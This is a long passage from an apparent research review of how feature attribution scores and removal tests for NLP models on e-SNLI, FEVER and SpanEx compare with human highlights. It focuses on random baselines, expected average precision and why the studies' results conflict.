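A model could still produce these rankings through a shortcut. "Married" and "daughter" are the kind of detail people add when asked to write a neutral hypothesis, and a model might react to such words without using the premise. The rankings don't show whether the model did this or actually compared "a couple" with "married", because the test removes both at once. Removing only the hypothesis word, or replacing the premise with one that entails the same word, would help distinguish the two explanations.

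Even if the models do compare the texts, that doesn't show that they share a human inductive bias. By definition, something in a contradictory hypothesis clashes with the premise, so SNLI's labels alone could have led all six models to focus on the clashing words, whatever their biases. The study has no model trained on fewer labels, or on labels that fit two rules equally well, so it can't separate the models' biases from the effect of their training data.

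## What does beating a random baseline show?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues' main evidence is that phrases chosen by people score higher than phrases chosen at random. This rules out luck as the only explanation, but a model can beat chance through tendencies that have nothing to do with how the two texts relate.

### How well chance does

Suppose a text has n words, a person has highlighted h of them, and a method picks h words at random. Each pick lands on a highlighted word with probability h/n, so the expected number of hits is h²/n. Because there are as many picks as highlights, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of hits divided by h, and their expected value is h/n, the highlight density. With 24 words and 8 highlights, the expected F1 is one third.

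A method that can pick any number of words can beat that figure without any skill. If it picks all 24 words, precision is one third, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Fayyaz and colleagues avoid this by picking exactly as many words as the person marked.

The study's random picks, averaged over 100 draws, scored 26.5 percent on e-SNLI and 33.9 percent on FEVER. Before fine-tuning, the attention weights of Llama-2, one of the models tested, scored 31.7 percent on e-SNLI and 32.2 percent on FEVER. Llama-2 was therefore about five points above chance on e-SNLI and almost two points below it on FEVER, even though its two scores were nearly the same.

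The same problem arises within e-SNLI, where people highlighted close to 40 percent of the words for entailment and 16 percent for neutral. An F1 of 0.3 would be worse than chance on the entailment pairs and nearly twice chance on the neutral ones. A simple correction is to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect overlap is 1:

corrected score = (F1 − h/n) / (1 − h/n)

When a method picks exactly h words, this number equals kappa. An F1 of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.32 on e-SNLI and 0.24 on FEVER.

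Many studies instead report average precision, which needs no fixed number of picks. It is the mean of the precision at each highlighted word in the ranking. A random ranking is expected to score above the density, h/n. About h/n of the words above any point are highlighted, but each highlighted word also counts as a hit for itself, which raises the score, especially near the top. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, points out that people usually treat the density as the exact value, and that the error is large for small collections, which would include a pair of short sentences.

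The exact value is easy to derive. Let q = (h − 1)/(n − 1), which is the share of highlights among the other words. If a highlighted word is at rank i, the expected precision there is 1/i for the word itself plus q × (i − 1)/i for the words above it. Averaging over all n ranks gives

expected average precision = q + (1 − q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n

For 8 highlights in 24 words this is 0.41, not 0.33. The random baselines in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* agree much better with this formula than with the density:

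| Dataset | Words per item | Highlighted words | Density | Formula | Measured random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.573 |

The formula column uses average lengths, which probably explains the small gaps that remain. An average precision of 0.5 would be excellent on the film reviews, good on e-SNLI and below chance on the tweets.

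How much random scores vary also matters. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives both the expected value and the variance of average precision when only the top k items are considered. For F1 in the 24-word example, the standard deviation is about 0.14 on a single item. The standard deviation of the average falls to 0.008 over 300 such items, the size of the test sets that Fayyaz and colleagues use, and to 0.0014 over the 9,824 test items in e-SNLI. On the full e-SNLI test set, a lead of one percentage point over chance would be highly significant, so the size of the lead and the kind of chance it is measured against matter more than statistical significance.

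### Doubling the chance score without comparing the sentences

Suppose 12 of the same 24 words are content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers), 12 are function words such as "the" and "is", and all 8 highlights are content words. If a method picks 8 of the 12 content words at random, each pick has an 8 in 12 chance of matching a highlight. The method's expected F1 is two thirds, double the chance score.

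This method doesn't use the relation between the sentences, so it would pick from the same 12 words whether the label was entailment or contradiction. A model with an F1 of 0.5 would comfortably beat random words and still do worse than this method, so we would learn very little from the fact that it agrees with people more than chance does.

A slightly better method also leaves out words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise, because the e-SNLI instructions steered workers away from highlighting them. Suppose two of the 12 content words are the same noun, once in each sentence, and neither is highlighted. Leaving them out gives 8 highlights among 10 candidates, so random picks now score 0.8. This method compares the sentences only by checking for identical strings.

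Real highlights are less tidy because people sometimes mark function words. The example shows only that the gap between random words and random content words could be large enough to explain an apparently strong result. Testing whether it does would take an afternoon.

### A ladder of baselines

Each baseline below controls for a different way of scoring well without reasoning as people do. The last column covers the comparisons by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Fayyaz and colleagues, as well as *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* and an entailment study by Prasad and colleagues.

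| Baseline | What a score above it rules out | Tasks it was run on |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Overlap due to highlight density alone | Entailment, fact verification |
| Random phrases of matched length | An advantage from phrase length, or from choosing neighbouring words | Entailment, fact verification |
| Content words only | A general preference for nouns, verbs and the like | Neither |
| Words matched for frequency and position | A preference for common words, or for one part of the text | Neither |
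| Words absent from the other sentence | Simple detection of unrepeated words | Neither |
| Highlights borrowed from another item | Habits that don't depend on the item | Entailment |
| Attributions from an untrained model | Effects of the architecture and the attribution method | Entailment |

The usual baseline is a random selection of words, and even this isn't always easy to beat. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, explanations made of single words often agreed with human annotations less than random choices did. A method can do worse than chance if it consistently favours words that people skip, and Sun and colleagues note that some explanations emphasise prepositions.

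Baselines that pick random phrases instead of random words, such as Random Phrase and Part Phrase in SpanEx, have about the same expected overlap, because each word still has about an h/n chance of being highlighted. The choice matters more in removal tests, where deleting four neighbouring words is more likely to remove a whole phrase than deleting four scattered words.

The lack of a content-word baseline is the most serious gap, because attribution methods may themselves favour certain word classes. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) proposes this as one reason methods disagree, and examines six of them on e-SNLI with ten fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. If the hypothesis is right, a method that favours nouns will agree with people more than one that doesn't, even when both explain the same model.

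A content-word baseline would still not account for preferences among content words. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019) tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input. On e-SNLI, LIME matched human highlights more closely than attention weights did, but it tended to choose common words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", over the words that mattered for the particular sentence pair. A fair control would pick words by how often people highlighted them in the training data, regardless of the pair. LIME might have beaten that control, but its lead over attention weights doesn't show whether it would have.

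Position can help just as much. On neutral pairs in e-SNLI, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis makes up a third of the text and 16 percent of all the words are highlighted, random picks from the hypothesis alone would score 48 percent. A model that ignores the premise would get the same advantage, and so would seem more human-like.

The closest existing test of words absent from the other sentence is the "dangler" category in SpanEx. On neutral SNLI items, removing danglers from the hypothesis affected the models more than removing random phrases did. But danglers are phrases that annotators left unmatched, so if an annotator had linked "kids" to "children", "kids" would not be a dangler even though the word is absent from the other sentence. The study also tests danglers as one of its relations rather than using them as a baseline for the others.

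In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) used the borrowed baseline for entailment, pairing each input with an explanation that someone wrote for a different one. A model that always gives high scores to the same positions or the same frequent words gains nothing over this baseline. The baseline is therefore stricter than random words, but a model can still gain an advantage over it by spotting which content words aren't repeated in a given pair.

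*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* ran the last baseline, on e-SNLI, by computing attributions for networks with random weights. When words were scored by gradient size, the trained transformer reached an average precision of 0.615. The untrained one reached 0.255, slightly below the 0.297 for random words. So neither the architecture nor the attribution method picks out highlighted words by itself.

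For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, the same method scored 0.502 after training and 0.410 before. More than half of its lead over random words was therefore present before it had learned anything about entailment. The trained LSTM started from pretrained word vectors, which could partly explain this if the untrained copies kept them. A researcher who had compared the trained LSTM only with random words would have credited the whole lead to what the model learned.

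A model with random weights has had neither general pretraining nor fine-tuning, so even the transformer result can't show which of the two produced the agreement. Separating their effects would require a third model that is pretrained but not fine-tuned.

### What removal scores look like when nothing is left

Human highlights can also score poorly on removal tests even when they are reasonable. Carton and colleagues tested the highlights in six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. Comprehensiveness for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, was between 0.3 and 0.5, and was highest on e-SNLI. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests. The lower scores with a more accurate model suggest that sufficiency doesn't measure only the quality of the highlights.

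Sometimes a human highlight scores poorly because the annotator left out something important. In one FEVER item, the claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the highlight omits the album's title. Its sufficiency is 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. In other cases, the model's default answer distorts the score. Carton and colleagues also trained models to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. A harmless comment has nothing to highlight, and their model predicts "no attack" when it gets no text. One such item has a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of zero, but neither number measures how well the words were chosen.

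They therefore measure what the model does with an empty input and use it to rescale both scores:

null difference = p(full input) − p(empty input)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(full input) − p(highlights alone)] / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(full input) − p(input without highlights)] / null difference

Suppose a model predicts a label with probability 0.9 on the full input, and gives the same label 0.8 on the highlights alone and 0.75 without the highlights. If an empty input gives that label a probability of 0.1, the null difference is 0.8, normalised sufficiency is about 0.88 and normalised comprehensiveness is about 0.19. If an empty input gives it 0.7, the null difference is 0.2, normalised sufficiency is 0.5 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.75. The highlights therefore look mainly sufficient in the first case and mainly comprehensive in the second, although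 the raw scores are the same in both.

The correction changed some of the results. Removing highlights from FEVER items had seemed to affect refuted claims more than supported ones, but this difference largely disappeared. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa turned out to have a strong bias towards "neutral", although the three labels are equally common.

SpanEx divides its scores by the number of tokens removed but doesn't correct for the empty input. This makes its averages hard to compare across labels. Contradiction may score higher than neutral partly because the models tend to predict "neutral" when words are missing. Rankings within a label are safer, since the same tendency affects every relation.

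Fayyaz and colleagues provide the numbers for a similar correction. They mask words and record how often the model's answer changes. These are the percentages after fine-tuning:

| Task and model | Random words masked | Highlighted words masked | All words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 27.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
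| FEVER, Mistral | 5.0 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-2 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| FEVER, Llama-3 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 29.7 |

Masking the highlights has about the same effect on both tasks relative to masking the entire input, with 61 to 81 percent of the full effect on FEVER and 63 to 87 percent on e-SNLI. The highlights seem to matter far less on FEVER because masking even the entire input changes only 19 to 30 percent of the answers there. Masking random words has 22 to 36 percent of the full effect on FEVER and 35 to 47 percent on e-SNLI. The highlights clearly beat random words on both tasks, though again the random words include many function words.

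Before fine-tuning, masking everything changed fewer than 2 percent of the answers from Mistral and Llama-2. On e-SNLI, none of the word selections that Fayyaz and colleagues tried changed more than about 2 percent either, so failing to beat a random baseline there would have meant very little. But on FEVER, masking random words changed 12 percent of Mistral's answers, far more than masking everything did, so the effect of masking everything is a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit.

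Carton and colleagues also compare highlights with thinned-out versions of themselves. They remove a random share of the highlighted words, increase that share step by step, and measure both scores again. Sufficiency on e-SNLI falls quickly, so the remaining highlights soon stop supporting the prediction. Comprehensiveness mostly falls slowly, which means that putting a few highlighted words back into the rest of the text doesn't restore the prediction. If a single word such as "sleeping" were enough for the model, putting it back should often have restored the prediction. They conclude that the words depend on one another. This is some evidence against a single-word shortcut, which beating random words doesn't provide.

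The amount of training also adds noise to all these scores. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the data, while its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept changing, including sufficiency on FEVER. Two equally accurate copies of a model can therefore get different removal scores, so a small lead over chance in one copy is weak evidence.

### Keeping the number of words equal

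A method can also do well on a removal test because it keeps or removes more words than other methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a measure that Zhao and Shan proposed. The measure keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, blanks the vectors of the others, and checks how close the output stays to the original, so a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more of the text.

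On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores beat six of the seven real attribution methods on sufficiency, but only because they left more words in the model's input.

Huang and Chan fix the expected share of words kept, which they call π, by raising every score to a power. For example, word scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and keep the words in the same order. The software finds the power that brings each method to the same π, then repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

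With this control, the attribution methods beat random scores only when the model kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They tested sentiment, yes/no questions and open-ended generation, not entailment or fact verification.

Sun and colleagues controlled the number of removed words on SNLI and FEVER by counting the words in each item's top phrase pairs and removing that many for every type of explanation. Their random baseline matched this number only on average across the dataset. Single-word explanations always beat the baseline on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but phrase-pair explanations struggled to beat it on sufficiency for FEVER.

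Matching the number of words avoids the overcorrection that SpanEx introduces by dividing by that number. For the human pairs in SpanEx, matching would mean removing the same number of words from the same two sentences of the same item.

### Inputs that nobody would write

The deeper objection to removal tests is that they give the model text unlike anything in its training data. When "Two women are running" becomes "Two are", the prediction may change because the evidence is gone or because the input is strange, and both causes produce the same score.

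Carton and colleagues tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar input from that of missing evidence. They trained one RoBERTa model on full texts and another on the highlights alone, then tested both on highlights alone. On e-SNLI, the first model was considerably less accurate on highlights than on full texts, and the second did significantly better than the first. At least some of the first model's loss therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

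However, this gain may be partly an artefact of e-SNLI. Workers could not highlight the premise of a neutral pair, so a model that sees only highlights gets an empty premise for those items and can learn that an empty premise means "neutral". The amount of highlighted text also differs by label. More generally, retraining measures how much information the highlights contain for a new model, not how the original model used them.

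Softer forms of removal reduce the problem but do not solve it. Huang and Chan concede that inputs with blanked vectors may still differ from natural text. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the words that seemed to matter changed considerably depending on how the input was altered, for example by deletion or added noise.

Comparing human highlights with random words does not fully control for the effect of leaving gaps in the text, because some gaps damage a sentence more than others. People mostly highlight words such as subjects and verbs, and a sentence is harder to understand without these than without "the". A model that made no special use of the highlighted words, but became erratic whenever a sentence lost its main nouns and verbs, would still react more strongly to their removal than to the removal of random words. Removing equally many unhighlighted nouns and verbs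 from the same sentences would do similar damage to the grammar, so comparing against that would show how much of the highlighted words' larger effect remains.

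## Do attribution scores find the highlighted words more often than chance?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested human-marked phrases by removing them. Other researchers compared attribution scores with the marked words and got opposite results for BERT fine-tuned on entailment. The scores picked out the highlighted words far more often than chance on e-SNLI, but mostly didn't on the SpanEx annotations. The models were nearly the same, so a difference in the annotations most likely explains the opposite results.

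### Nine ways of scoring words on e-SNLI

The older result comes from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, which Atanasova led three years before co-writing the SpanEx paper. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, and trained an LSTM and a convolutional network (which reads text through short windows of neighbouring words) on the same data. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

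The researchers scored the words with Shapley values, LIME, deletion and three gradient methods. One of the gradient methods, guided backpropagation, lets only non-negative gradients pass back through certain units. A gradient has one number for each entry in a word's vector, so the researchers condensed it into a single score in two ways, by taking its length and by averaging its entries, which gave nine sets of scores for each model.

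Agreement with people was one of five properties they measured. Another was a removal test: they masked 10 percent of the words, then 20 percent and so on, starting with the highest scores, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. If a method finds the words the model needs, performance collapses early and the area is small. These are the results for BERT on e-SNLI:

| Scoring method | Average precision against highlights (higher is better) | Area under the masking curve (lower is better) |
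|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient, length | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| Gradient, length | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Guided backpropagation, length | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Gradient, average | 0.614 | 37.98 |
| Deletion | 0.537 | 55.24 |
| Shapley values | 0.511 | 56.05 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 |
| Input-times-gradient, average | 0.356 | 56.98 |
| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.340 | 53.43 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 |

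All nine methods beat chance on agreement, most of them easily. Untrained copies of BERT scored slightly below chance with every method. Across the three kinds of network, 26 of the 27 combinations of trained model and method beat random scores on e-SNLI.

The other three properties concern the scores themselves. The researchers tested whether the scores could predict the model's confidence, whether two copies of a model with similar internal activity on an input received similar scores, and whether one model received similar scores on inputs it processed similarly. They assumed only that scores resembling human highlights would be easier for users to understand, and conceded that such scores need not explain the model's prediction.

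The deletion method shows why they were right to be careful. It found the highlights well above chance, but masking its top words hurt BERT hardly more than masking random words. (Shapley values look even worse, but their masking score matches the random one to the last digit, including the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.)

### From single words to pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, extended the comparison to fact verification and to pairs of words and phrases. This is the preprint of their paper on a unified diagnostic framework, published at a conference in April 2025. They fine-tuned BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. BART is a transformer with one half for reading text and another for generating it. Its F1 scores were about 85 on both datasets, a little below BERT's.

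They used Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, and calculated each for single words, for pairs of words with one from each text, and for pairs of phrases. The pair scores require a new calculation. With Shapley values, the score of one word given another is calculated using only the subsets that already contain the other word, and the pair's score is the average of the scores in both directions.

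In the imaginary model from earlier, where one complete clash is enough for a contradiction, "women", "men", "running" and "walking" each score 0.15 as single words. As a pair, "women" and "men" also score 0.15, but "women" and "walking" score only 0.05. So only the pair scores show which word clashes with which.

For attention, the pair score is the average weight between the two words. For integrated gradients, the researchers used a method that applies a similar calculation to the attention links. To get phrase pairs, they ran the Louvain algorithm from the SpanEx study on each set of word-pair scores and averaged the scores inside each resulting phrase pair.

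Sun and colleagues then calculated average precision for each SNLI and FEVER item in SpanEx and averaged it over the items to get mean average precision. They allowed each form of explanation the same number of words. For the random baseline, they drew words, word pairs or phrase pairs at random, matching the average number of phrase pairs. In the table below, the single-word rows show whether the method found the words annotators marked, and the other rows show whether it paired words or phrases as the annotators did.

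| Model and dataset | Form | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Single words | 75.54 | 77.62 | 70.74 | 76.33 |
| BERT, SNLI | Word pairs | 29.02 | 37.02 | 35.06 | 23.42 |
| BERT, SNLI | Phrase pairs | 30.18 | 57.40 | 39.40 | 33.82 |
| BERT, FEVER | Single words | 58.07 | 56.88 | 61.07 | 63.10 |
| BERT, FEVER | Word pairs | 3.96 | 10.27 | 21.30 | 10.23 |
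| BERT, FEVER | Phrase pairs | 19.92 | 28.12 | 27.45 | 19.33 |
| BART, SNLI | Single words | 65.74 | 73.71 | 70.44 | 73.34 |
| BART, SNLI | Word pairs | 32.36 | 35.17 | 33.06 | 13.80 |
| BART, SNLI | Phrase pairs | 37.36 | 47.33 | 34.18 | 28.25 |
| BART, FEVER | Single words | 59.43 | 52.15 | 57.56 | 60.93 |
| BART, FEVER | Word pairs | 4.71 | 2.64 | 10.54 | 8.64 |
| BART, FEVER | Phrase pairs | 22.86 | 20.66 | 18.72 | 16.76 |

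Single-word scores beat chance in only 2 of the 12 comparisons, both with attention weights on SNLI, and never on FEVER. Even those two results are doubtful, because the leads of 1.29 and 0.37 points are smaller than the 3-point difference between the random single-word scores for BERT and BART on SNLI. Those random scores should be about the same, since the items are the same and a random choice of words doesn't depend on the model.

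### Why random words score above 70

A random score of 76.33 is surprisingly high, since random scores on e-SNLI reached only 0.297, or 29.7 on the same scale. The cause must be the set of words counted as correct, which the paper describes in two conflicting ways. In the main text, Sun and colleagues compare single words with all the words pooled from the human pairs in SpanEx, but in an appendix they give e-SNLI as the source of the single-word highlights for SNLI.

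The published SNLI figures almost certainly use the pooled SpanEx words, because the e-SNLI highlights mark too few words to produce a chance score of 0.763. By the formula for the expected average precision of a random ranking, about 20 words in a 27-word item would have to be marked for chance to reach that score, and even more if the researchers cut the ranking off before the last word. The e-SNLI highlights average only 5.3 words per item. Merging the highlights of all three e-SNLI annotators raises the share to about a third of the words, but chance would still be only about 0.43.

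The pool is so large because Ray Choudhury and colleagues wanted every part of an entailed hypothesis paired, because high-level phrases include words such as "two" and "are", and because it combines three annotators' phrases. In the example of the women running and the men walking, the high-level phrases cover every word of both sentences, so any ranking of the words would score 100.

With so many words marked, average precision mostly measures whether a method ranks the few unmarked words last, rather than whether its top word decides the label. This probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. Shapley values for a fine-tuned BERT scored 0.511 on the e-SNLI highlights, where chance was 0.297, and 75.54 on the pooled words, where chance was 76.33.

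The FEVER result is harder to dismiss. Its chance scores of 61 to 63 suggest that people marked roughly 60 percent of the words, which leaves more room for a good ranking to score above chance. Yet all six single-word scores fell below chance, by 1.5 to 8.8 points, so the methods seem to favour words outside the human pairs. The cause could be the models or the attribution methods. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* found on e-SNLI that different attribution methods systematically select different classes of word.

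### What the pairs add

Pairs beat chance much more often than single words did. Phrase pairs beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons and word pairs in 9 of 12, with all three word-pair failures on FEVER. Phrase pairs built from BERT's attention weights on SNLI had the best result, scoring 57.40 against 33.82 for chance.

Sun and colleagues also split the pairs into single words and scored these against the pool. The words scored above chance in 15 of 24 comparisons. On FEVER, they scored 8 to 13 points higher than the words the same method had chosen singly, which the researchers take as a sign that pairs are closer to human reasoning.

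Some of that gain appears even without a model. On FEVER, words from random pairs score 3 to 9 points higher than randomly chosen single words. One half of each pair always comes from the claim, which is short and probably consists mostly of marked words, whereas a single random word usually comes from the longer evidence.

The researchers also conclude that pairing the right words remains difficult, because BERT's best score for phrase pairs on SNLI (57.40) is well below the best score for the words inside phrase pairs (78.26). Relative to chance, however, the phrase-pair score is the better one, at 23.6 points above its random baseline compared with 1.3 points for the word score.

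For the same reason, phrase pairs aren't clearly better than word pairs. Phrase pairs have higher raw scores in all 12 comparisons, but their chance scores are higher too. Measured in points above chance, word pairs score higher in five of the six comparisons on SNLI, and phrase pairs score higher in five of the six on FEVER.

It is also unclear how the researchers matched phrase pairs. A premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8 contain 3,780 possible pairs of phrases, so a random pair would almost never exactly match one that a person marked. To get a chance score of 33.82, the researchers must have credited partial matches or drawn the random pairs from a much smaller pool. The models beat chance in either case, but their phrases didn't necessarily have the same boundaries as people's.

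Many of the pairs in SpanEx link a word to the same word or a close synonym in the other text. Attention weights that connect similar words would find many of these pairs whether or not the model used them to choose the label. Comparing against random pairs doesn't control for this. A better baseline would link each word to the most similar word in the other text.

### How both Copenhagen results can be true

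The 2023 paper concluded that models share the human bias, but in the later paper, also co-written by Atanasova and Augenstein, single-word explanations mostly failed to beat chance. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In 2023 the researchers removed the phrases people had selected and measured the total effect on the model. In the later study they ranked words by attribution and measured how well the ranking matched the human selection.

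A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose, for example, that a person marks five of an item's ten words. One marked word contributes 0.50 to the model's output, the other four contribute nothing, and each unmarked word contributes 0.02.

Removing the five marked words lowers the output by 0.50, compared with an average of 0.30 for five random words, so the human selection beats chance in the removal test. In the ranking, the decisive word comes first, the five unmarked words come next and the other four marked words come last. Average precision is 0.52, below the 0.61 expected from a random ranking.

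This is close to what happens when people mark phrases. In the item about Natasha Lyonne, the contradiction comes from "1979", but the high-level phrase also includes "born April 4". A model that depends only on the year within that phrase is using good evidence. It will do well on a test that removes the phrase and badly on one that checks the ranking of all the words.

The two results are therefore compatible, but together they support a weaker conclusion than the 2023 one. Human-marked phrases contain words that matter to the models. This doesn't mean the models' most important words are generally the ones people marked, and on FEVER the single-word scores provide no evidence that they are. The later paper doesn't withdraw the earlier claim, but its conclusion reports "agreement with human inductive biases" for phrase pairs, which are one form of explanation.

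### Comprehensiveness against agreement

Sun and colleagues also compared the three forms on removal tests. Phrase pairs, which agreed best with people, did worst on comprehensiveness. They always beat random choices, but single words were the most comprehensive in 7 of 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other 5. On sufficiency, phrase pairs came first in 7 of 12. The researchers describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people, and suggest that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users.

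Equalising the number of words could produce much of this trade-off. If each explanation is limited to nine words, the two phrases about Lyonne's birth use all nine, including "in" and the comma. An explanation made of individually chosen words could include the two years and seven other useful words. The filler words that make a phrase look like a human annotation replace words that affect the model. This kind of trade-off would appear even if the model and the annotator relied on exactly the same evidence.

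As further support, the researchers point out that Shapley values did well on comprehensiveness but worst on pair-level agreement. Their tables show this for BERT, where Shapley values had the lowest pairing score in all four cases. For BART, they were lowest in only one of four cases and had the highest score for phrase pairs on FEVER.

The e-SNLI results from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* also count against a general trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. For BERT, the four methods that agreed best with people were also the four for which masking the top words hurt the model most. Evidently, a method can do well on both measures when the highlights are single words. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study without changing its science and describes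 the tension between the two as a persistent challenge, particularly for phrase pairs.

### Exact scores, and rankings that need no model

Attribution scores are usually estimates, so a poor match with the words people highlighted could be due to estimation error. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) built a small transformer that removes one source of error. They designed it to run on optical hardware and replaced the usual operations with ones that make each label's probability a ratio of polynomials.

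To explain a prediction, they hold the denominators at their values for that input, which leaves a polynomial of degree at most 200 in the word strengths. Integrated gradients are normally approximate because they use a limited number of steps, but a weighted sum over 100 suitable points is exact for a polynomial of this degree. The word scores then add up to the label's probability minus the roughly one third it gets with no information, with an error below one part in a trillion.

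Only this sum is exact. Deleting a word also changes the denominators, so the scores could still be wrong about which deletion matters most. Tongloy and colleagues therefore tested deletion separately on 1,000 e-SNLI test pairs. They also measured agreement by taking as many top-ranked words as people had highlighted and calculating the share of those words that were highlighted. They merged the three annotators' highlights, which puts chance agreement at 0.354.

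| Ranking | Agreement with highlights | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|
| New model, exact scores | 0.520 | 44% |
| Ordinary transformer, integrated gradients | 0.468 | 31% |
| Ordinary transformer, attention times gradient | 0.55 | 40% |
| Last token first, no model | 0.585 | 6–8% |
| Rarest content word of the hypothesis first, no model | 0.582 | 21–24% |
| Random | 0.354 | 5–6% |

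The exact scores agreed with the words people highlighted far more often than chance. They also agreed more than integrated gradients did for an ordinary transformer of the same size, although a ranking from that transformer's attention weights and gradients agreed more than either. The exact scores also did well on deletion. Deleting the top-ranked word changed the answer in 44 percent of pairs, and only 53 percent of pairs had any single word whose deletion would change it.

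But two rankings that use no model agreed with people better than any of the models. One lists the tokens from last to first. People tend to highlight late, rare words in the hypothesis, so a method that prefers such words scores higher, however the model uses them. Even a random ranking of the hypothesis's tokens scored 0.501. Tongloy and colleagues recommend comparing agreement scores with these rankings instead of with chance, and their own exact scores fail that stricter comparison.

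The deletion results show that agreement with the highlights reveals little about which words a model uses as evidence. Listing the last token first gives the best agreement in the table, but deleting that token changes the answer hardly more often than deleting a random one. In the new model, ranking words by attention gives almost the same agreement as the exact scores (0.51), but deleting the top-ranked word changes only 31 percent of answers.

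The researchers' simplest model averages the word vectors of each sentence and compares the two averages, using neither word order nor attention. Its accuracy was 77.79 percent, about the same as the new transformer's 77.45 percent and the ordinary one's 76.62 percent. Its gradient-based scores had an agreement of 0.47 with the highlighted words, and deleting the top-scoring word changed 43 percent of its answers. Agreement well above chance therefore doesn't require a model that can tell "the dog chased the man" from "the man chased the dog".

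Tongloy and colleagues trained all of these models from scratch on e-SNLI, without pretrained word vectors, so none is a fine-tuned pretrained transformer. A fine-tuned BERT is more than ten points better at the task, and it may also be better at finding the highlighted words. Its best average precision on e-SNLI is 0.624, against a chance level of 0.297. That margin over chance is larger than any in the table above, but it comes from a different measure and a sparser set of highlights. Scoring the last-to-first ranking with average precision on the same items would show whether BERT also beats a baseline that uses only where people tend to highlight.

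## How much depends on the attribution method?

On e-SNLI, the same fine-tuned BERT scored from 0.340 to 0.624 against the same human highlights, depending only on the attribution method. An agreement score therefore reflects both the model and the method.

### How far the rankings differ

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of ranking words on fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

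On SNLI, the word rankings from LIME and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.15, which means they ordered about 58 percent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent expected for unrelated rankings. Two approximations of Shapley values had a tau of only 0.09, although both are meant to estimate the same quantity.

Tau overstates the disagreement between methods because the order of "the" and "is" near the bottom of the ranking counts as much as the order of the top two words. In one sentence from a film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet their average tau was 0.01.

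There may also be no single correct ranking. If two words contradict each other, nothing determines which matters more. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, argues that methods can disagree while each remains faithful to the model. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help with measuring agreement with people. If two rankings are equally faithful and one overlaps with the human highlights twice as much as the other, there is no single level of agreement to report for the model.

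### Nouns, determiners and full stops

Studies also differ on which methods best match human judgments of which words matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out two conflicting results. Attanasio and colleagues found that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were closer to human judgments than gradient methods, while *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* found the reverse. When Kamp and colleagues ran their own test on e-SNLI, the plain gradient, LIME and a Shapley approximation generally matched human judgments best, but the scores depended on the number of top-ranked words counted.

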